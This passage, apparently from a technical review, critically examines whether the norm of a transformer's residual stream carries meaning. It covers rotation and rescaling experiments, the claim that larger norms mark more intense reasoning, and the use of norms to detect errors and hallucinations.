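Halving a vector moves its endpoint by half the vector's length, while scrambling it moves the endpoint about 2.8 times as far, as did the fully random rotations discussed earlier. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so the extra distance alone would make the KL divergence from scrambling about 8 times as large as that from halving. That could explain the whole gap for the two small sets of directions. The ratio of 61 for the remainder is much larger, which suggests that direction does matter more, though the square rule becomes unreliable for a change this large.

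Guda also let the models write up to 64 tokens after the change, on 84 prompts that included stories in several languages, code and mathematics:

| Change to the remainder | Depth | Outputs identical to normal | Outputs that differ from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 12% | 6.1% | 64.8% |
| Halved | 12% | 38.8% | 12.4% |
| Scrambled | 70% | 9.6% | 83.3% |
| Halved | 70% | 47.4% | 28.5% |

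Scrambling changed more outputs than halving did in all ten models at both depths. Most of the changed outputs were still coherent. At the earlier depth, the models produced broken text in 2.5% of cases after scrambling and 1.5% after halving. In one example, the model still replied kindly and offered help to a user who felt sick, but in different words.

Halving the remainder turns the stream as well as shortening it, because the other parts keep their size. Suppose a stream of norm 100 consists of a remainder of norm 96 and other parts with a combined norm of 28. Halving the remainder shortens the stream to 55.6 and turns it by 14°, while scrambling the remainder turns the stream by about 85°. The experiment therefore compares a large loss of length and a small turn with a very large turn at constant length. If the small turn causes much of the damage from halving, the experiment would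 understate how much more direction matters than length. Halving the entire stream would avoid this problem by changing only its length.

Guda motivates these tests with the idea that a stream's length can vary only slightly. In seven models, the norm of the last token's stream had a standard deviation of only 2.3% to 3.6% of its mean across 40 prompts. These prompts came from a set of short questions with many rewordings, so they don't show how much norms vary between ordinary tokens, where Figliolia and Millidge found much larger differences. Guda attributes the small variation partly to normalization at every layer, but pre-norm models don't normalize the stream itself.

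### Scaling one part of every write

A further way to separate the two effects is to change the writes. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each write into a part parallel to the stream and a part perpendicular to it. If the parallel part is α·x and the perpendicular part is p, multiplying the parallel part by s gives the new stream

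(1 + s·α)·x + p

Only the perpendicular part of a write turns the stream, but the parallel part affects how far. If the stream has norm 100 and the write has a parallel part of 10 and a perpendicular part of 10, the write turns the stream by 5.2°. Without the parallel part the turn is 5.7°, and without the perpendicular part it is zero. Removing either part moves the endpoint by 10, but removing the parallel part changes the turn by only 0.5°, compared with 5.2° for the perpendicular part.

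He et al. changed the parallel and perpendicular parts of the attention and MLP writes at all layers of Qwen3-1.7B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity by tens of thousands for attention and by millions for the MLPs. Scaling the parallel part by a wide range of factors did far less damage. With the parallel part of attention's writes removed, the model averaged 59.2% on seven tests, compared with about 61.6% for the unmodified model.

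These changes can still hurt performance, and the MLPs were the most sensitive to them. Perplexity rose quickly when the factor on the parallel part of their writes was below 0 or above 1. The formula suggests one reason. If a write cancels half of the stream, α is −0.5, and tripling its parallel part multiplies the old content by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which reverses it. When α is closer to 0, the changes still compound. If every write lengthens the old content by 10%, removing the parallel parts of 20 writes reduces that content's weight relative to later writes by a factor of 6.7.

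He and colleagues also give a reason to be careful when comparing edits at equal distance. Inside the attention unit, they tried removing the part of what a token receives from other tokens that is parallel to the token's own value vector. In Qwen3-0.6B, this changed attention's output by 49% of its norm, compared with 25% for removing the part parallel to the stream. Yet in Qwen3-1.7B it did less harm than removing the part parallel to the stream, with an average accuracy of 60.1%. An edit that moves a vector further can do less harm, so matching the distances doesn't make a rotation and a rescaling equally strong tests.

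Finally, they trained models from scratch without the part of attention's writes that is parallel to the residual stream. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 58.5% to 58.8% with 1.4 billion parameters and from 60.2% to 60.9% with 2.7 billion. The gains are small, but the models evidently don't need attention to lengthen or shorten the stream, though their MLPs could still do so.

### How much weight the results can bear together

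Across several model families and quite different methods, changes that turn the stream directly usually do more damage than changes that mainly affect its length. The experiments support this ranking more strongly than any particular ratio of damage. Only TinyLlama shows the reverse ranking, and it is also the only RMSNorm model in the comparison at equal displacement. However, the Qwen, Llama and Mistral models in Guda's tests also use RMSNorm and follow the usual ranking. This is evidence against RMSNorm as the cause of the reversal, although the changes in those tests differed in size.

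The results suggest that small differences in norm have a small effect. In Pythia-410M, δ = 1 changes the norm by 4% to 7% at each of eight layers and raises the loss by 0.009. Changes of 20% to 33% at each layer raise the loss by 0.700, so differences of this size can matter when they accumulate. The example of arithmetic and small talk involves a 20% change at just one layer. That case falls between these two, and none of these experiments measures its effect.

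The agreement result is the strongest evidence here that length plays a special role, but it could occur without any sublayer reading the norm. A better test would rescale the streams once, by a factor within the natural range, and use the same factor for both sentences of a pair. If agreement still worsened more than other predictions, grammar would depend unusually strongly on the relative sizes of what earlier and later sublayers write to the stream.

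## The claim that a larger norm marks more intense reasoning

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for the norm as a signal in *The Tell-Tale Norm*. They argue that the norm of a token's stream measures how intensively the model is reasoning, and support this with a theorem, correlations, an intervention and three methods that raise accuracy. The paper's lay summary on the conference website says that the norm "reveals exactly where and how hard it is thinking".

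The argument starts from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of many fixed directions, called features, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. Training penalizes large multipliers, so only a few features are active on any one token, and researchers can often work out what a feature stands for.

Zhang and colleagues trained one SAE per layer on streams recorded while the models answered MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Each model answered both with written-out reasoning (thinking mode) and directly. The reasoning features are those whose average activation rose most in thinking mode. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the top five of these features became much more active in about the last quarter of the layers, where the norm of the stream also rose sharply. The norm was higher in thinking mode than in direct answers.

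They then computed rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities put the data in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| Model | Norm and reasoning features, all layers | Norm and output entropy, last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The second column uses output entropy because tokens where several continuations are plausible often mark decision points in a chain of reasoning. Three other statistics, including the entropy of the attention weights, had much weaker or negative correlations with both quantities.

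### What the theorem proves

The theorem compares the average stream over all tokens of a thinking response with the average over a direct one. It makes four assumptions:

1. The SAE's feature directions have length one and are nearly perpendicular to each other.
2. The SAE reconstructs the stream with little error.
3. The average direct stream is a base part, and the average thinking stream is the same base plus a reasoning part nearly perpendicular to it.
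4. One set of features captures the base, and an essentially separate set captures the reasoning part.

The first two make the squared norm of a stream roughly equal to the sum of its squared feature activations. The other two make the difference between the squared norms of the two averages, D, roughly equal to the squared norm of the reasoning part. If Δzᵢ is the rise in reasoning feature i's average activation and E collects the approximation errors, the theorem states

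c₁·√(D − E) ≤ Σ Δzᵢ ≤ c₂·√(D + E)

The constant c₁ is close to 1, and c₂ is √k, where k is the number of reasoning features active at once. With 25 active features, the upper bound is about five times the lower bound even when E is negligible.

Nothing in the proof is specific to reasoning. If a model answers in French instead of English, and French adds a part nearly perpendicular to the base, the same theorem shows that the norm measures French. The theorem also applies only to averaged streams, while the correlations and the three methods use the norms of individual tokens. Two perpendicular streams of norm 100 have an average of norm 71, so one response can have longer streams than another but a shorter average, if its streams vary more.

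Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions in the last quarter of the layers of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B. The base had a norm of about 186 and the reasoning part about 117. The cosine between them was only 0.057, which supports the third assumption. These values imply that the average thinking stream has a norm of 225, 21% more than the base, and that D is about 16,100.

The SAE's reconstruction error was 8.7%. If this is the norm of the error relative to the norm of the stream, the paper's formula puts E at about 16,800, which makes D − E negative and the lower bound vacuous. The formula assumes the worst case, and the actual errors are probably much smaller, so the relationship may well hold. But the support for it would then come from the measurements, and the proof would add little.

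### Depth and kind of token

The correlation with reasoning features combines data from all layers, and both quantities rise with depth. An invented example with two tokens shows how much this can matter:

| Layer | Norms of the two streams | Activations of a reasoning feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 and 60 | 2 and 1 |
| 20 | 100 and 120 | 4 and 3 |
| 30 | 200 and 240 | 6 and 5 |

Within every layer, the residual stream with the larger norm has the weaker activation, yet the rank correlation over all six pairs is 0.83, about the same as the reported values.

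SAE activations also depend directly on the norm of the input vector. The SAE multiplies the stream by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, so doubling the stream roughly doubles every active feature's activation if the biases are small. An SAE that reconstructs streams with four times the norm from unit-length directions needs activations about four times as large. Even features for punctuation would therefore tend to correlate with the norm across layers.

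Zhang and colleagues partly control for this. In their plots by depth, they divide the activation of the reasoning features by their activation in direct answers at the same layer, which removes much of the general growth. The ratio still rises late in the network, so thinking mode seems to differ more from direct answering there. They don't report a correlation within any single layer. They also found that the late rise in the norm persisted when they changed the SAE's settings, but this was guaranteed because the norm of the stream doesn't depend on the SAE.

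The correlation with output entropy is better evidence. A token has only one output entropy, whatever the layer, so growth with depth can't produce this correlation, though differences between kinds of token might. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the tokens with high norms are mostly words such as "if", "then", "so", "but" and "not". Many continuations are possible after "but", whether or not the model is solving a hard problem. Thinking-mode output also contains more of these words than direct answers do, which could explain part of its higher norm. Comparing the same words in both modes would show how much of the difference remains.

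Zhang and colleagues explain the high norms by analogy with image classifiers, in which a longer feature vector can separate the correct answer's logit from the others. In a pre-norm language model, the final normalization removes that length before the logits are computed. Greater separation between the logits would also mean lower entropy, but Zhang and colleagues report a positive correlation between norm and entropy.

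An appendix suggests instead that hard tokens have residual streams with large norms because they received large corrections in training. But its gradient formula omits the final normalization, which makes the loss independent of the final stream's norm. With that step included, the gradient at the final stream is perpendicular to the stream.

### Multiplying high-norm states by 0.1

To test whether high norms matter causally, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the residual streams of selected tokens by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers. They selected either tokens whose norm exceeded a threshold for the layer or the same share of tokens at random. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). The Llama model had further training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

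| Model | Share of tokens per layer | GSM8K, high norm | GSM8K, random | GPQA, high norm | GPQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5% | 92.3% | 95.1% | 28.8% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 11.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 33.6% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 47.6% | 48.6% |
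| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5% | 80.1% | 85.9% | 37.6% | 44.0% |

Suppressing the high-norm tokens lowers accuracy much more than suppressing random ones in Qwen3-14B, and somewhat more in the Llama model. The other models show the same pattern, although the random-token results for Qwen3-32B seem to have their columns in the wrong order. As printed, they would mean that suppressing random tokens raised GPQA accuracy from 64.4% to 83.9%.

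In one example, a word problem about three friends sharing money, the model still reached the right answer, $120, with 271 of 2,048 tokens suppressed at random. Suppressing 91 high-norm tokens reduced its output to fragments.

Multiplying a stream by 0.1 makes every later write to it count ten times as much, by the rescaling identity. The random results show that this is destructive on any token. The shares in the table are per layer. The last quarter of Qwen3-8B is nine layers, so a random rate of 1% per layer affects about 9% of the tokens at least once.

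The comparison with random tokens shows that high-norm tokens matter more than average ones, but it doesn't show that their norm is the reason. Cutting the norm to a tenth should affect the direction of a high-norm stream less. Suppose the next write is perpendicular to the stream and has norm 20. If the stream's norm is cut from 300 to 30, the write turns it by 34° instead of 4°. If the norm is cut from 100 to 10, the write turns it by 63° instead of 11°. So unless the writes to high-norm tokens are also much larger, the cut changes their directions less, even though it harms the model's output more.

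Output entropy is a simpler explanation. When several next words are almost equally likely, a small disturbance can change which one the model picks, and a wrong choice at "but" or "if" can change the rest of the answer. High-norm tokens tend to have high entropy, so intervening on them would affect these points more often than intervening on random tokens. A fairer comparison would use random tokens with the same entropy.

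None of the reported runs reduces the norm of the high-norm streams only to the usual level for their layer, or increases it to see whether reasoning improves. These changes would be closer to naturally occurring differences, and we can't predict their effect from the experiment with a factor of 0.1.

### Using the norm to improve answers

The three methods need no extra training:

- **Recursion** runs a layer again on its own output when a token's norm is unusually high compared with earlier tokens.
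- **Steering** stores earlier high-norm streams, picks the one most similar in direction to the current stream, and adds a multiple of it.
- **Selection** generates several answers and picks the one with the highest score based on norms.

Averaged over the models and tests, accuracy rose by 4.51% in relative terms, and by 9.13% on hard tasks such as AIME, an American mathematics competition. A relative gain of 4.51% takes an accuracy of 60% to 62.7%. The results for Qwen3-4B show how the effect depends on the task. The last column is a test of factual questions, which the average doesn't include:

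| Method | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 95.4% | 28.8% |
| Recursion | 70.0% | 95.5% | 25.2% |
| Steering | 66.7% | 96.7% | 25.2% |
| Selection | 66.7% | 96.2% | 26.8% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses on factual questions to overthinking. They still think that the norm measures how much computation the model is doing, but that more computation doesn't always help.

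Recursion adds computation at the chosen tokens. Using a fixed threshold instead of an adaptive one lowered AIME accuracy to 23.3%, and allowing eight repetitions lowered it to 36.7%, so the timing and amount of recursion matter. But without a run that repeats layers equally often at random tokens, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the norm.

The steering experiment offers a better comparison because it tests the norm against other signals for when to intervene. On AIME 2024, steering guided by entropy or token probability lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 56.7%, while SAE features raised it to 65.0% and the norm raised it to 66.7%. The norm therefore seems useful for choosing when to intervene. However, the main text describes the trigger as a high-norm peak, while the algorithm in the appendix adds the stored residual stream after a run of low-norm tokens, so it is unclear which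 pattern produced the gain.

The stated purpose of choosing a similar stream is to make the current one as long as possible, but the next layer responds only to the change in direction. The more a vector of a given norm lengthens the stream, the less it turns it. For example, adding a vector of norm 30 to a stream of norm 100 gives a norm of 128 and turns the stream by 6° if their cosine is 0.9. If the cosine is 0.5, the norm is only 118, but the stream turns by 13°.

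### Longer answers and larger sums

The main text defines the selection score as the sum of the norms across all the answer's tokens and all layers from one third of the way up the model. Longer answers therefore tend to score higher. Suppose one answer has 2,000 tokens with an average norm of 110, and another has 2,500 tokens with an average norm of 100. The second has the larger sum, 250,000 per layer against 220,000, even though its average norm is smaller.

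Results in an appendix partly answer this objection. The default score there is the number of norm peaks divided by the number of tokens, and it did about as well as the plain sum. Both reached 66.7% on AIME 2024, and they reached 60.0% and 62.5% on AIME 2025. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. The paper gives yet another definition elsewhere, the sum of peak heights over the last third of the answer, so it is unclear which version produced the main results. Zhang and colleagues don't compare any version with choosing the longest answer.

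The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. The total norm for AIME and GPQA is two to three times that for the grade-school problems, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to longer responses. The ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's depends less on response length, and it is also highest for AIME and GPQA. This is better evidence that the norm is linked to difficulty, though the tasks also differ in vocabulary.

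Output length can also confound other measures of internal activity. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's hidden states varied more with thinking mode on, but the outputs were also much longer.

### The norm as a by-product of features

As in the earlier example of arithmetic and small talk, the norm can correlate with reasoning without having any effect of its own, because a feature that increases the norm usually also changes the residual stream's direction.

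The norms of 186 for the base and 117 for the reasoning part show how large the turn can be. Treat the two averages as the streams of single tokens, and scale each to length one, as normalization does up to a constant:

| Stream | Norm | Part along the base | Part perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 186 | 1 | 0 |
| Thinking | 225 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Direct answer, stretched | 225 | 1 | 0 |
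| Thinking, shortened | 186 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The reasoning part lengthens the stream by 21% and turns it by 31°. Rescaling the direct stream to norm 225 or the thinking stream to norm 186 doesn't change the reasoning content of either. An observer who sees only the norms would misclassify both rescaled streams, but the next layer would receive the same input as before.

A feature for French that was as strong as the reasoning feature would produce the same norm. If reasoning replaced other content of equal size instead of adding to it, the norm would stay the same even though the direction changed. How well the norm detects reasoning therefore depends on what else varies between the prompts.

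Zhang and colleagues accept part of this. They call the norm a coarse indicator and "not a complete or one-dimensional characterization of reasoning", and they point out that a token can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to reasoning features. They also find that mathematics produces rare but large peaks in the norm, while knowledge questions produce smaller and more frequent ones. Their position is compatible with the norm being a by-product. Their experiments don't support the stronger claim that the high norm itself is necessary for reasoning.

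### Detecting errors and unfamiliar input

Other researchers have used the norm to look for errors. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) tested GPT-2 Small on three kinds of prompt: nearly empty ones such as "The", ambiguous ones, and technical phrases that the model had almost certainly never seen, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene". The model continued 15 prompts of each kind for 60 tokens each, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times.

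The average last-layer norm was 237 for the unfamiliar phrases, compared with 246 and 244 for the other two. It was lowest for the unfamiliar phrases in 19 of the 20 runs, but the difference from the nearly empty prompts was statistically significant in only four. Two measures of direction, based on cosine similarity to clusters of tokens, did no better. Korun also shows that treating every token as an independent observation makes differences look significant 4 to 16 times as often, because tokens from the same text resemble each other.

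Zhang and colleagues found higher norms on harder tasks and where the model was less certain, while Korun found lower norms on unfamiliar material and interprets them as lower confidence. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but a high or low norm has no fixed meaning. Korun also describes the measured vector as the one that produced the logits. In GPT-2 that would be the vector after the final LayerNorm, whose norm, as noted earlier, doesn't measure the stream's length.

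The clearest difference in Korun's study was in the input embeddings of the generated tokens. These embeddings had larger norms for the unfamiliar phrases, and differed significantly from those for the ambiguous prompts in 18 of 20 runs. A token's input embedding is the same in every context, so this result reflects only which words the model chose, and these were mostly rarer ones.

Trained probes that use direction can do much better. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested them on three models with about 7 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple linear classifier reached 0.952. Removing the single direction that separates the average positive example from the average negative one reduced detection to chance. These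 results aren't directly comparable with Korun's results for the norm, because Korun used a much smaller model and different prompts.

Other detectors include the norm without isolating its contribution. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) combines it with the mean, the standard deviation and several other statistics at each layer. In *Trust in One Round* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues use the norm of an average state as one of 70 features. They take the states from a separate BERT model that reads the finished answer, so their results are not evidence about the norm inside the model that wrote the answer.

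A single number computed from a model's activations can sometimes separate inputs almost as well as a trained probe. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) used the dispersion of activations, which need not behave like the norm, to separate famous athletes from obscure ones. Dispersion scored between 0.971 and 1.000, and a probe scored between 0.998 and 1.000. However, a model whose activations distinguish the names may still be unable to answer questions about them. By the strictest criterion, the smallest model answered none of 42 questions about the famous athletes correctly.

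A norm is also useful for error detection only if it adds information that the output doesn't already provide. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from output information alone. Adding hidden states then raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. A norm that mainly tracks output entropy would probably add less than the full hidden states did.

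Finding a direction that predicts errors doesn't show that the model uses it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes detected hallucinations from a model's activations, but that the steering method it tested failed to correct them.
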